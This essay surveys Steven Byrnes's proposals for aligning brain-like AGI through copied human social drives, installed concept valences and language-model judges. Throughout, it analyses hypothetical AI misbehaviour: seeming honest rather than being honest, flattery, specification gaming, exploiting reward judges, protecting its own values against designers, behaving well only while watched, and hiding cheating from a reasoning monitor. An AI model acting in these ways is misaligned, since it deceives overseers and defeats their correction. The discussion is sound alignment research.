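Priya sees her friend Sam slip on an icy step and land on his elbow. According to *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), her innate circuits register that she is attending to a person, that he seems to be in pain, and that he is a friend. They also give her a jolt of arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. The outcome is a negative reward, so Sam's fall feels bad to her and helping him feels like a relief. Roughly,

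R = g · f · p

where g is her arousal, f runs from +1 for a friend to −1 for an enemy, and p is how much pleasure the other person seems to feel, with pain counting as negative. The formula is neater than the theory. Byrnes suspects that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do, and that behaviour changes in kind when the balance tips.

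This reward would solve the problem with Millidge's version of empathy, in which the agent soon stopped valuing Ahmed's chocolate. Suppose the agent now gets a reward of k from watching Ahmed eat chocolate and still gets 1 from eating its own. In the earlier formula, V = a·s + b·m, the weights settle at a = k and b = 1 − k. The agent then continues to value Ahmed's chocolate at k, however long it learns.

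Priya would also feel bad if she heard about the fall by telephone. Byrnes explains this kind of reaction with the example of a spider. If a spider were punishing only when seen, people would learn to shut their eyes and feel better. So the brain has to send a real punishment when someone merely believes there is a spider nearby. He thinks it does this with small learning systems between the cortex and the innate circuits, which can set off the innate reaction themselves. The same systems let people feel bad about a friend's misfortune when they only hear about it.

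### Approval Reward

Suppose that Priya tells a joke and Sam looks at her and laughs. The same circuit registers a friend's pleasure and rewards her, but this time he is thinking about her, so she learns to want, more narrowly, for Sam to feel good about *her*. Byrnes thinks many of the circuit's strongest responses come when another person is attending to us. Eye contact, a face turning towards us and someone saying "hey" all seize our attention. A person who barely notices strangers in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact should therefore end up motivated more by a desire for admiration than by compassion.

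At first Priya gets the reward only when Sam is in the room. Then the learning systems associate the reward with the thought of his being pleased with her, so she gets some of it when she hears that he praised her, or when she imagines telling him what she has done. The imagined reward is weaker, but she can have it whenever she likes. Byrnes thinks most people do this thousands of times a day, usually without noticing. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of someone saving up for a car. On his account, she gets pleasure from saving right away because she can picture her friends admiring her discipline, even though she seems to be putting up with three dull months for a later benefit.

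In this theory, a person feels pride when she thinks of herself as someone she admires would see her and likes the result. Byrnes believes that pride is the source of most desires people identify with, as opposed to urges they would rather not have. Someone whose friends all love hiking will think of her wish to go for a walk as the real her, and of her wish to stay in bed with a novel as laziness. Among bookish friends it might be the other way round. If the people she admires prize honesty, she will feel a little proud when she hands back extra change that the shop would never have missed, which means she has internalised the norm.

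On Heyes's account, the Victorian child's pleasure in standing up should fade once the smiles stop. Byrnes's theory also helps with this difficulty. It holds that the child's own reward function responds to the thought of the smiles, so her pleasure need not fade.

A programmer could not get the same result by secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot kept a rule. Byrnes expects such a robot to learn to want someone to notice it keeping the rule, and to break the rule when nobody could notice. The robot can hide its actions from the programmer, but it cannot hide its thoughts from a reward function of its own that can read them.

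### Finding concepts that nobody labelled

The main engineering difficulty is getting innate code to read what the cortex has learned. Byrnes pictures this learned content as an enormous list of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Priya's list includes a pattern for "Jun just told me that Xiu thinks I'm cute". That thought should trigger quite a different feeling from "Jun just told me that Fang thinks I'm cute", but the two patterns are made of the same kinds of data, so innate code has no easy way to tell them apart.

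His proposed solution relies on something the innate circuits do know, which is the state of their owner's body:

1. When Priya hurts her own elbow, her brainstem registers the pain. A small learning system takes this as the right answer and learns which patterns in her cortex go with it. In effect, it has labelled her concept of pain.
2. When Sam falls, innate detectors for things like faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means "I am thinking about a person".
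3. For a fraction of a second, this signal stops her attending to her own body. Her cortex is busy with Sam, so any pain pattern active in it now belongs to her idea of him.
4. The learning system recognises the pattern and signals pain. Because the "person" signal is on, the innate circuits treat the pain as Sam's.

The learning system must not learn during the last step. If it did, it would gradually unlearn the label, because the pain pattern is active then even though Priya's own body is fine. Byrnes therefore proposes that the system learns only while she is attending to her own body.

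Social instincts can therefore respond only to what other people seem to feel. If Priya imagines that Sam is looking at a saxophone, her brainstem can't use that information because it contains no concept of a saxophone. If Byrnes is right, a norm about saxophones could motivate her only through her own or someone else's feelings about it.

### Three ingredients

Byrnes says designers would need three ingredients to build these drives into a machine. The first is a set of concepts for human emotions that code outside the learned model can recognise. Designers could give the machine emotions of its own and then copy the brain's method, although a program in a data centre has no body to injure. They could instead let it watch many videos of people, so that it forms these concepts while learning to predict what people do, and then search inside it for the concepts and label them. They could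 also try to write the concepts by hand, but Byrnes thinks this misses the difficult part, which is how embarrassment connects to blushing, spilt wine, silence and everything else. He leans towards searching and labelling. Even then, a machine that goes on learning will revise its concepts, and the old labels may stop fitting. He adds that nobody has a complete theory of human emotions to guide the search.

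The second ingredient is a way to make the machine use these concepts when it deals with people. Ordinary software for recognising faces and speech could serve as the innate detectors, and a small reward for paying attention to people would help.

Third, those thoughts have to trigger the rewards. Video would be enough for Sympathy Reward but not for Approval Reward, because nobody in a video is thinking about the machine that is watching. Byrnes suggests plain conversation, in which the machine solves a problem and a person says "great!". So his plan needs something like an upbringing, and reading alone would not be enough. The plan also lets designers choose whose approval counts.

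### Bob and the wine

With both rewards in place, designers would still have to influence which qualities the machine took pride in. Byrnes describes two routes, using the example of Bob, a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the first route, which Byrnes calls "person-first", Bob's best friends and favourite celebrities all think wine is wonderful. When he talks about wine, he finds their visible pleasure rewarding. Later he also finds it rewarding to imagine them watching him choose a bottle, and before long he thinks of himself as a wine person.

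The second route, "desire-first", begins with Bob loving the taste of wine. Because wine excites him, he comes to like and admire people who talk about it with enthusiasm, whether acquaintances or characters in films. These people would admire a connoisseur, so Approval Reward leads him to want to be one.

Byrnes thinks a second mechanism may have the same effect. Bob's excitement about wine affects his sense of how other people feel about it, so when he tells them about tannins, he feels that they must be delighted. Byrnes knows an eight-year-old who begs him to watch a video-game boss being beaten, hears that he doesn't care, and thanks him joyfully anyway. If this kind of pleasure depended on a false belief, an intelligent machine would soon correct the belief and lose the pleasure. Byrnes now suspects instead that one thought interferes with another, which could last, but he is unsure.

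### Why praise might teach the wrong lesson

When parents deliberately teach honesty, they mostly do it person-first, by admiring honesty and letting the child see that they do. Byrnes doubts that this would work on a machine. He imagines that designers have made the approval of a man called Hugh rewarding to the machine. Not everything that wins Hugh's approval will be honest, but all of it will involve Hugh expressing approval.

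Suppose Hugh hears a hundred answers. Eighty-five are honest and sound honest, ten are false but sound honest, and five are honest but sound like excuses. He approves of all 95 answers that sound honest, but only 85 of the 90 that are honest. A machine that keeps learning from his approval will drift towards sounding honest.

Byrnes thinks the machine would more likely learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. A predictive learner is always working out how people will react in the next few seconds, and their reactions depend on how it comes across. If so, designers couldn't count on stopping the training after the machine had learned real honesty but before it had learned to fake it.

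Byrnes prefers the desire-first route, in which designers would give the machine a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. This alone would do little for safety, since any capable agent has practical reasons to avoid being confused. But combined with Approval Reward, it might grow into pride in being truthful and clear with other people, as Bob's taste for wine grew into connoisseurship. Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and says this is how he explains his own scruples about honesty. He admits that the idea may appeal to him partly because the machine would resemble him.

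The evidence for this route is thin and comes mostly from one man's introspection. Many curious people lie. Curiosity explains why a machine would want to know the truth better than it explains why the machine would tell the truth to others. For honesty toward others, Byrnes relies on Approval Reward, the component that might teach the machine to flatter people. He keeps approval from real people in the plan because he thinks it also has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, and he expects the balance between the good and bad effects to be messy.

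### Caring about the wrong things

Byrnes's notes describe several ways copied instincts could go wrong. One is that the machine might care about the wrong set of beings. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it spent resources on them.

In people, these boundaries depend partly on motive. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and the easiest way to stop the unpleasantness is often to look away. People also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, or unimportant, or really doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps looking. He thinks this is partly because Approval Reward makes it pleasant to imagine oneself as a compassionate person. A machine with sympathy alone might therefore learn to avoid noticing suffering.

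Byrnes would tune the machine's detectors to people but not animals, reasoning that people generally want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice from them. Animals would then get only as much protection as people want for them, and people currently want little for chickens.

Another problem with Sympathy Reward is that a powerful machine that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes thinks ordinary sympathy also pushes people slightly towards acts like slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. He thinks most people would never do this because Approval Reward makes them proud of respecting what others want.

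He isn't sure that this restraint would hold. The machine might follow every norm while gradually nudging the norms towards accepting the heroin. He presents the arguments as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist replies that a machine with foresight would notice what it was doing to the norms and dislike it. The optimist also argues that with extremely strong sympathy the machine would maximise pleasure and with extremely weak sympathy it would do nothing for anyone, so some strength in between must give a useful balance. The pessimist calls this argument inconclusive, with good reason. The machine's behaviour might flip abruptly from one extreme to the other, and even if there is a good setting, nobody knows what it is.

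### The chance of being caught

Byrnes was long undecided about whether good conduct depends on some chance of being caught. The pessimist in his dialogue starts from Byrnes's own experience. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed, and this deters him because it could happen. The pessimist argues that a superintelligent machine could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, so nothing would deter it. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation among people of roughly equal power, who can shame one another, but would fail between a superintelligence and us. If the machine simply craved admiration, it might even brainwash people into adoring it.

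The optimist answers that people also care what audiences who could never catch them think. Someone may ask what Jesus or a favourite cartoon character would think, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. The pessimist objects that some people write themselves into fan fiction so that the character can compliment them. The optimist replies that this is very uncommon.

The pessimist then concedes that imaginary audiences may work for a while, but argues that people who have no social contact, or unchecked power over others, tend to start thinking and behaving badly. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who ran Singapore for some thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need an occasional real rebuke, designers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it. The pessimist doubts this, because a system that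 stopped learning from real reactions would end up with standards that no longer fit a changing world.

Finally, the optimist reconsiders the thought of being caught in a lie. It bothers Byrnes even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, but annoying people in public hardly troubles him if he is confident that he's right. So he seems to fear falling short of his own idea of himself more than he fears disapproval. Byrnes himself concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the motives are set up in a particular way. His best guess at how to do that is the desire-first route.

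One reader thought the pessimist had conceded too easily. Someone who enjoys being right in public may be counting on other people to agree with him eventually, in which case real approval still matters to him. The human evidence can't settle the dispute, because no person has ever been sure, for decades, that nobody could find out what they did or do anything about it. Children who copy pointless steps in an empty room show only that the behaviour can continue for a few minutes without an audience, and Lee faced elections and colleagues.

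Another reader suggested making the machine averse to risk instead, so that it would prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes answered that this works only while seizing power is risky, and a superintelligence that could act in the world without anyone checking could take what it wanted at no risk. He regards risk aversion as quite different from kindness, since a machine that only feared being caught would wait until it had a very good plan.

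### Who starts the telling-off?

Another reader accepted that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms, but asked how people began to enforce them. Scolding a liar wins admiration only if onlookers already take scolding as a sign that the scolder values honesty, and nobody could have learned this before the first scolding.

Byrnes proposed two stages by which people come to scold others for breaking norms. In the first, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will buy only one. Alice gets angry at Beth because Beth's campaign for sushi makes her evening worse, without any norm being involved. People who see many quarrels like this learn that anger shows what someone cares about. In the second stage, Carol, who admires Doris, hears Ella say something Doris would think dishonest. Carol scolds Ella because she expects Doris to conclude that Carol cares about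 honesty, and the thought of Doris's approval is pleasant. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes had not worked out exactly how Beth turns from a friend into an enemy in Alice's mind.

The first stage depends on the bottom row of the table, which Byrnes wants to omit from an AGI. The AGI could still learn the second stage from people, who often scold one another. It might then punish rule-breakers to impress whoever it admired. Designers may not want a powerful AGI to have that habit, especially if the people it admired had bad norms.

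It is harder to say whose approval the machine would want. Another reader argued that birds have preferences, but nobody cares whether a bird approves of their lunch, and an AGI might regard human opinion the same way. Byrnes replied that the answer would depend on the details of a much more concrete design, in which programmers could adjust many settings.

His own theory suggests that designers would need to adjust this reward deliberately. He used to think that people want approval from those they admire. He now thinks they want it from anyone whose reactions feel important to them, such as a boss they only mildly like. His nine-year-old son was desperate to impress his parents but did not care at all about impressing a four-year-old who idolised him. As a machine became more capable, people's reactions would affect it less, so it might come to care as little about our approval as the boy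 did about the four-year-old's. Designers would have to make the machine feel that certain people were important, even if it had no practical reason to care about them.

### What neuroscience supports

Byrnes is more confident in some parts of his theory than others. He considers three parts "rock-solid": the division between learning and innate regions, innate detectors for other members of one's species, and learning systems that link concepts to innate reactions. He feels fairly good about the idea that the brain briefly reads another person's feelings through its own labels. He calls the specific circuit for sympathy and approval much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. The circuit appears in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint version of the theory, which he still describes as a sketch. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, another writer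 endorses his division of the brain, which is the least speculative part of the theory.

Independent experiments support the general claim that the hypothalamus contains social drives. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues described two groups of neurons in the preoptic area of the mouse hypothalamus. One is active when a mouse has been alone and seems to drive it to seek company. The other is active when the mouse rejoins its companions and seems to signal that it has had enough. Seeing and smelling other mice did not satisfy the need without touch. Social need thus looks much like hunger, and the neurons are close to where Byrnes guesses his "person" signal is. But he treats loneliness as a separate drive from sympathy and approval, and a mouse can want company without caring how its companions feel.

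Helping behavior in rats is closer to sympathy. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats would free a trapped stranger if it belonged to a strain they had lived with, but generally not otherwise. Rats fostered from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain but not strangers of their own. This fits the idea of an innate drive whose targets depend on upbringing, which is roughly what Byrnes wants for a machine. But he points out that rats might help one another for simpler reasons, such as finding a happy rat's squeak rewarding to hear.

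His guess that the brain reads other people's feelings in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex also has some support. In 2019, Maria Carrillo and colleagues reported neurons in the rat's anterior cingulate cortex that respond both to the rat's own pain and to the sight of another rat in pain. Such neurons could be part of his mechanism, but they would also fit Millidge's theory that the overlap between one's own pain and another's needs no special circuit, or Sotala's suggestion in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* that simulating other people already brings a weak wish to please them.

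The human evidence on approval mostly shows that praise is rewarding. In a 2008 brain-imaging study by Keise Izuma and colleagues, some of the same parts of the striatum became active when volunteers learned that other people thought well of them and when they won money. Byrnes would expect this result, but so would Heyes, who thinks much of the value of approval is learned.

No experiment has tested Byrnes's most distinctive claim, that one small circuit produces both compassion and the desire for approval, and nobody has found the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. A reader of *Social drives 1* doubted that a single friend-or-enemy switch could explain both feelings, since people envy their closest friends and feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes has suggested elsewhere that people switch quickly between two ways of seeing the same person. He proposes looking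 for the circuit by finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing its connections downstream, one group of neurons at a time. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would also help, and he thinks one is feasible within years.

Engineers could build something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward even if the brain works differently. But they would then lose the main reason to expect the machine to turn out like a decent person, which is that billions of people have grown up with the same drives.

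## Could designers make it value a concept it has learned from text?

Byrnes has also proposed a shorter route that needs no copied instincts. In his 2023 plan for what he called "mediocre alignment", designers would let the AGI learn about people from text and video, search its world-model for a concept such as "human flourishing", and manually set that concept's valence very high to give it motivational force.

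Byrnes compares the result to a person who falls in love with the moon after someone she idolises tells her, at an impressionable age, that it is the best thing there is. Afterwards everything with the moon in it appeals to her, including posters, trading cards and the idea of going there, and a villain's plan to blow it up appals her. People give valence to things like the moon even though, strictly, it makes no sense to call them good, because they are neither something to do nor a state of affairs to bring about. He thinks a brain-like AGI plausibly would too.

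As a simplification, he treats the valence of a thought as a weighted average of the valences of its parts:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is the valence of one part, and each w is the share of attention that part gets. Suppose "human flourishing" has a valence of 100 and everything else has 0. The thought of recharging its batteries, by itself, then has a valence of 0 for the AGI. If the AGI thinks of recharging so that it can help people flourish, and a third of its attention is on the flourishing, the thought has a valence of about 33, so the AGI recharges.

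The plan goes roughly as follows:

1. Designers train the AGI for ability until it understands what people mean by "human flourishing". They have to step in before it is able and willing to resist them.
2. They look for the concept, for instance by recording which parts of the world-model become active when someone in a video says the words.
3. They test the candidate by checking when else it becomes active and what it connects to.
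4. They give it an extremely high valence and let the AGI's other likes and dislikes fade.
5. They let the AGI learn to like whatever helps. If keeping a to-do list serves flourishing, the list picks up some valence of its own, though less than flourishing has.

Byrnes uses "human flourishing" as an example, and his reasons for choosing it show which concepts suit the plan. He passed over "coherent extrapolated volition", which means roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, because he has no idea what that would look like in practice. He also passed over "I am being helpful and open to correction", because designers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful to find that pattern, and they can't tell sincerity from pretence by watching it. Most norms present the same difficulty, since "I am keeping my promise" and "I am being honest" are also thoughts about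 oneself, which designers can't identify by showing the AGI videos of other people. The plan is therefore better suited to installing goals than rules of conduct.

In support of the plan, Byrnes argues that any chain of reasons for doing something has to end in a thought that simply seems good, so if one concept outweighs all the others, the AGI's deliberations should keep coming back to it. He also argues that the AGI wouldn't trick itself into believing that everyone was flourishing, because it would judge a plan to deceive itself by its present values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't be satisfied with a paper disc taped to the ceiling. Byrnes said he didn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, but it was the least bad one he had.

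Anthropic has done something like the search and the edit on a language model. In 2024, its researchers found the pattern of activity that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude and amplified it. Claude then brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything and described it as its own body. So people can find at least some learned concepts, and changing one can reshape behaviour. But the edit made Claude preoccupied with the bridge, which is different from making Claude care about what happens to it. A brain-like AGI might be easier to edit in this respect, because Byrnes expects it to store beliefs and desires separately. Designers could then change a concept's valence without changing the concept itself.

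Byrnes nevertheless wrote in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) that he had become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), a review of his year's work, he complained that the plan clashes with continual learning and would give the AGI motives unlike those of any agent that has ever existed.

### What the chosen concept contains

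The pattern that becomes active when someone says "human flourishing" might represent flourishing, a person saying those words, or a person saying them in a video. An AGI that valued the last of these would plan towards the wrong goal. Byrnes accepts this danger and relies on the third step to catch the error. He adds that the AGI must learn that the world is real and videos are not, which might take some training in a robot body. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) lists the same difficulty, finding unlabelled concepts, for a related family of methods in which a machine works out what a person wants and then wants the same thing.

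Even the right pattern would be a loose bundle of associations, and the designers would raise the valence of all of them. If the bundle for "human" includes having a body like ours, the AGI might stop people from altering themselves in ways they would welcome. A reader of the plan raised a subtler problem. If a machine can't tell a happy smile from a brave one, it will in practice value upturned mouths rather than happiness. Wide reading should help with that, since novels describe many brave smiles, but before raising the valence, the designers would still need to know which distinctions the AGI had learned.

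### What new knowledge does to it

The bundle will also change, because a brain-like AGI keeps learning. Today, the things we associate with flourishing, such as health, pleasure, friendship and making one's own choices, mostly occur together. New technology could separate them. Suppose the AGI works out how to make a drug that abolishes grief, and people who take it live longer and report more pleasure but stop visiting one another. Part of the concept fits this future very well and part fits badly. Byrnes can't say what the AGI would do. It might settle the matter almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. Or it might replace the muddled concept with better ones, which would start with no valence and so leave the AGI indifferent.

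People handle such cases by consulting their own reactions, which Byrnes thinks makes the problem look easier than it is. "Human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good", so when you ask yourself whether the grief drug counts as flourishing, you imagine it from several angles and notice how you feel about it. The concept seems to extend easily to new cases largely because your innate drives shape those feelings. An AGI without those drives would have only its learned associations to judge by.

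One objection is that language models answer such questions sensibly, even about strange science-fiction worlds. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those worlds are not really new to the models. He expects an AGI to meet things as unfamiliar as our world would be to an ancient Egyptian. Another reader thought he overstated the importance of innate drives. For most of history, people with ordinary social instincts lived alongside slaves and saw little wrong with slavery. This reader argued that much of what we now call morality came from culture and explicit reasoning, which a machine can learn. The example of slavery shows that innate reactions are a poor guide on their own, but it is weaker evidence that a machine without them would reason its way to anything better, since the people who argued against slavery could appeal to their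 audience's sympathy.

Some researchers hope to avoid the difficulty by finding a concept so precise that no discovery could blur it. Byrnes does not consider this hopeless, but he knows of no concept that is that precise, safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting the world against other, more dangerous AGIs. People also disagree about how badly things would go if the concept shifted, with some expecting human extinction and others a decent future that falls short of what it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting extinction but admits he has no crisp argument for it.

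### Update it or freeze it?

After the designers have installed the value, the AGI's ordinary learning will start to change it. A simple learning rule moves a valence v towards the reward r that follows:

v ← v + α(r − v)

The learning rate α sets how far v moves with each update. If v starts at 100 for thoughts of human flourishing, those thoughts bring no reward, and α is 0.01, then v is below 1 after 500 updates. The AGI would lose its concern for flourishing the same way Byrnes's imagined agent lost its interest in other people's chocolate.

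Designers could write a reward function that supports the installed value, for example by rewarding the AGI when people say they are doing well. But the more closely the AGI's desires match the reward, the more it will want whatever scores highest, even if the designers never meant to reward it. In Byrnes's example of this problem, known as specification gaming, an AGI rewarded for positive human feedback kidnaps people's families to make sure it gets that feedback.

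The alternative is to set α to zero for this one concept. The value then can't fade or drift towards the reward, but the AGI's knowledge keeps changing, until the concept it values no longer means what it meant at the time of the edit. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls this choice "the visceral reaction updating dilemma". Byrnes writes that he used to reject each plan because of one problem and then reject its replacement because of the other, until he began to suspect there was no solution. He now regards the dilemma as a fact of life that would apply to the human future even if nobody could build an AGI.

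The AGI might also stop its designers from deciding what it values. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. A man in a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. An AGI with plans for the distant future would have similar reasons to protect its desires, and it could edit its own code, which is much easier than brain surgery. The result could be welcome or disastrous, depending on whether its desires were good by then. Byrnes considers this self-protection a strong tendency rather than a certainty, because people often accept changes in what they want and see them as gaining wisdom.

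In 2026 he said if he had to choose, he would mostly let the updates continue, as they do in people, and trust the AGI to use its foresight to preserve the values that matter most to it. This counts against the 2023 plan, which relies on protecting one installed value from being outweighed. It also means the reward function has to be good, and avoiding that requirement was a large part of the plan's appeal.

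### Nothing to hold it back

Even if everything so far has worked and the AGI keeps wanting people to flourish, the fourth step has also removed its other likes and dislikes. Lying to a health minister would then have zero valence in itself, and positive valence if it got a vaccination programme approved. The fifth step makes this worse, because habits gain positive valence when they are useful, as deception often is.

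People who care deeply about an outcome usually have other feelings that restrain them, such as embarrassment, squeamishness and pride in dealing fairly. A ruthless optimiser would lack these restraints, and in his 2026 notes Byrnes says he does not know how to build one that would help with the danger from superintelligence without causing a catastrophe of its own. He can imagine installing a ruthless goal that is simple and concrete, or that concerns people's feelings, but he has no idea how to install one that takes a paragraph of careful English to state. The easier goals are bad ones, since an AGI that wanted only to please people would have reason to flatter or brainwash them.

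Designers could try to install honesty and respect for other people's choices alongside flourishing. But those are mostly thoughts about one's own conduct, the kind Byrnes couldn't see how to locate. Without much better tools for reading a network's internals, the plan could give an AGI an aim learned from human writing but not the scruples that usually accompany it, whereas a language model learns both together.

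### A judge that has read the books

Designers could base the reward function on human text instead of editing the AGI's desires. A language model trained on text about promises, queues and table manners would score a daily record of the AGI's actions, and the score would be the AGI's reward.

Language models already supply rewards to other language models. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two answers to the same question and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Developers train another network to predict these choices, and its score serves as the reward. Newer methods split the judgement up. Somebody writes a checklist for each task, and a language model ticks off the items. For a question about chest pain, these might include telling the patient to call an ambulance. If cᵢ is 1 when the answer satisfies item i and 0 when it doesn't,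 and wᵢ is the item's importance, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Anisha Gunjal and colleagues reported in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that training with such checklists produced better answers to medical questions than training on a single overall mark.

A language model can also write the reward function instead of serving as one. *Eureka* (Ma and Fan, 2023) gave a language model a task description and the source code of a simulated world, then had it write reward code and revise it according to how well robots learned from it. A simulated hand learned to spin a pen this way. Sapora and Mazoure (2025) have a language model work out reward code from examples of experts doing a task. People can read such code before they use it, which they can't do with a network's judgement. But pen-spinning is easy to measure, and nobody has written reward code for a social concept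 such as tact.

Learners exploit these judges, often quickly. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complaining that developers can't train a language model for long against a network that imitates human ratings, because the model soon learns to game it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a training run in which one language model checked another's answers against the correct ones. The learner ended up writing only empty openings such as "Thought process:", and the judge accepted them. Some judges even accepted a lone colon. The researchers largely fixed this by training a judge on examples of empty answers, but they could do so only because the trick was so easy to spot.

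Flattery is harder to spot. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model agreed with users far too readily. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company concluded that this had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

### Code and natural language

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that a brain-like AGI would bring back the old worry about genies who grant wishes too literally, because its reward function is written in code rather than natural language. One reply is that the code can call a language model to interpret what people mean. Byrnes allows for something like this in a footnote to another essay, saying that a reward function may contain its own learning system. He thinks specification gaming would still happen, but in a different form.

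So the disagreement is over how much a learner can search before it exploits the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge gives full marks to one in every 10,000 terrible plans. Someone who shows it a few plans, all made in good faith, will probably never see the mistake. A learner that tries a million terrible plans will find about a hundred that get full marks, and its training will steer it towards them. A more careful judge makes fewer mistakes, but a more capable learner can still find them by searching further.

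One reader of Byrnes's essays argued that words leave a lot of room for interpretation, and that a strong optimiser will choose whichever reading suits it. Another answered that 500 lines of Python have unintended loopholes too. A third pointed out that the brain manages with crude detectors. Its innate spider detector must make mistakes, but it works well enough because spiders don't look for ways to fool it. On this view, a language model could be a useful part of a reward function if the AGI seldom had much to gain by fooling it.

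The third reader also suggested making the AGI unsure what people want. It would treat a language model's knowledge of human values as a first guess and assume the worst about any plan that went beyond what it understood. The AGI itself would then see fooling the judge as a mistake. Byrnes suspects that methods of this kind would not work with a brain-like AGI, or would produce a much weaker one.

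### Silver and Sutton's proposal

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known recent proposal for rewarding an agent that learns mainly from experience. Their 2025 chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience* suggests building rewards from existing measurements, such as heart rates, exam results and profits. A neural network would choose and combine these to suit the user's request. If a user wanted to get fitter, for example, the agent's reward might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the user was dissatisfied, the network would adjust the mixture. Silver and Sutton argue that a little human feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning in this way.

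*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) replied with a list of ways the agent could cheat. It could fasten the step counter to a paint shaker, or threaten to kill the user unless they exercised. If the goal was to learn Spanish, it could bribe the examiner. Byrnes argued that letting the network choose among mixtures of a hundred measurements doesn't help if every mixture rewards something terrible.

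Silver said in an interview that an agent that noticed people's distress would change course before it covered the world in paperclips, though he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes objected that the agent could also stop the distress signals by force or by altering the people. A reader thought the objection was unfair, since an AI whose values were still forming would be too weak to coerce anyone, and people would correct its early attempts. Byrnes agrees that this kind of correction works today, when developers turn off a misbehaving program, change the reward and try again. He expects it to fail once an agent can foresee being turned off and plan around it, because the agent will then behave well while its developers are watching.

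A language model would be a better judge than a step counter. It would give the paint shaker a low score, because a paint shaker doesn't make anyone fitter, and it would give the threats a low score too. But it could score only what it was shown, so the AGI, like the robot whose programmer presses a reward button, would learn to break rules when nobody could notice.

Designers could have the judge read the AGI's thoughts as well, since human social drives also respond to what a person is thinking, as Byrnes repeats in *Reward Function Design* (2025). This is easy to test in language models, because many of them reason in words before they answer. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to read the reasoning of another and penalised it for planning to cheat. Under strong enough training, the penalised model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A brain-like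 AGI's thoughts would be harder to read, because many of them would be in concepts it had invented. Byrnes compares the task to judging Magnus Carlsen's chess from a printout of the connections in his brain. A reader answered that Carlsen's own innate circuits don't understand chess either and still manage to reward him, but those circuits, unlike the judge, don't have to catch him in a lie.

### What the judge leaves out

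Developers who train a language model against a learned judge usually tie it to its earlier behaviour. The model maximises

E[r] − β·D(π, π₀)

where r is the judge's score, π is the way the model now responds, π₀ is the way it responded before this round of training, D measures how far apart they are, and β sets the price of moving away. As *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains, the judge is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have already rated, and the penalty keeps the model close to it.

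In a language model, π₀ comes from imitating people, so staying close to it is fairly safe, and the judge only has to choose among things a person might have said. A brain-like AGI doesn't imitate by default, so it has no such starting point. Byrnes would not want the penalty for straying from π₀ anyway, because he thinks defending people against other AGIs will require an AGI to use strategies that nobody has tried.

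Language models therefore benefit from human text in both the judge and the behaviour being judged, while a brain-like AGI would benefit only in the judge. It could still learn a good deal from the judge about conduct it had no reason to disguise, such as how to greet a visitor or when to stop talking. The judge would be least reliable where following a norm would leave the AGI worse off, for example when it should admit an expensive mistake that nobody else has noticed.

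## How would one raise such a system, and how long would the lessons last?

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed programming a machine with a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He hoped this would be easier because he pictured a child's brain as a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. Engineers would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try a better one.

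Turing's machine would start with some built-in tendencies. It would tend to repeat whatever it had done just before a reward and avoid whatever it had done just before a punishment. He realised that this would be a slow way to teach, like making a child learn a poem by guessing the words and hitting him for every wrong guess. So Turing also wanted the teacher to give orders in some language, and he designed the machine to carry out any order it had come to accept, such as an order to do its homework.

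Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett (2014), in *Raising AI*, worked out the teaching in more detail. They list nine methods:

- giving extra rewards along the way
- splitting a task into parts
- starting with easier versions
- choosing instructive situations
- taking over the learner's movements, as a tennis coach does
- demonstrating
- coaching
- explaining
- doing the task together

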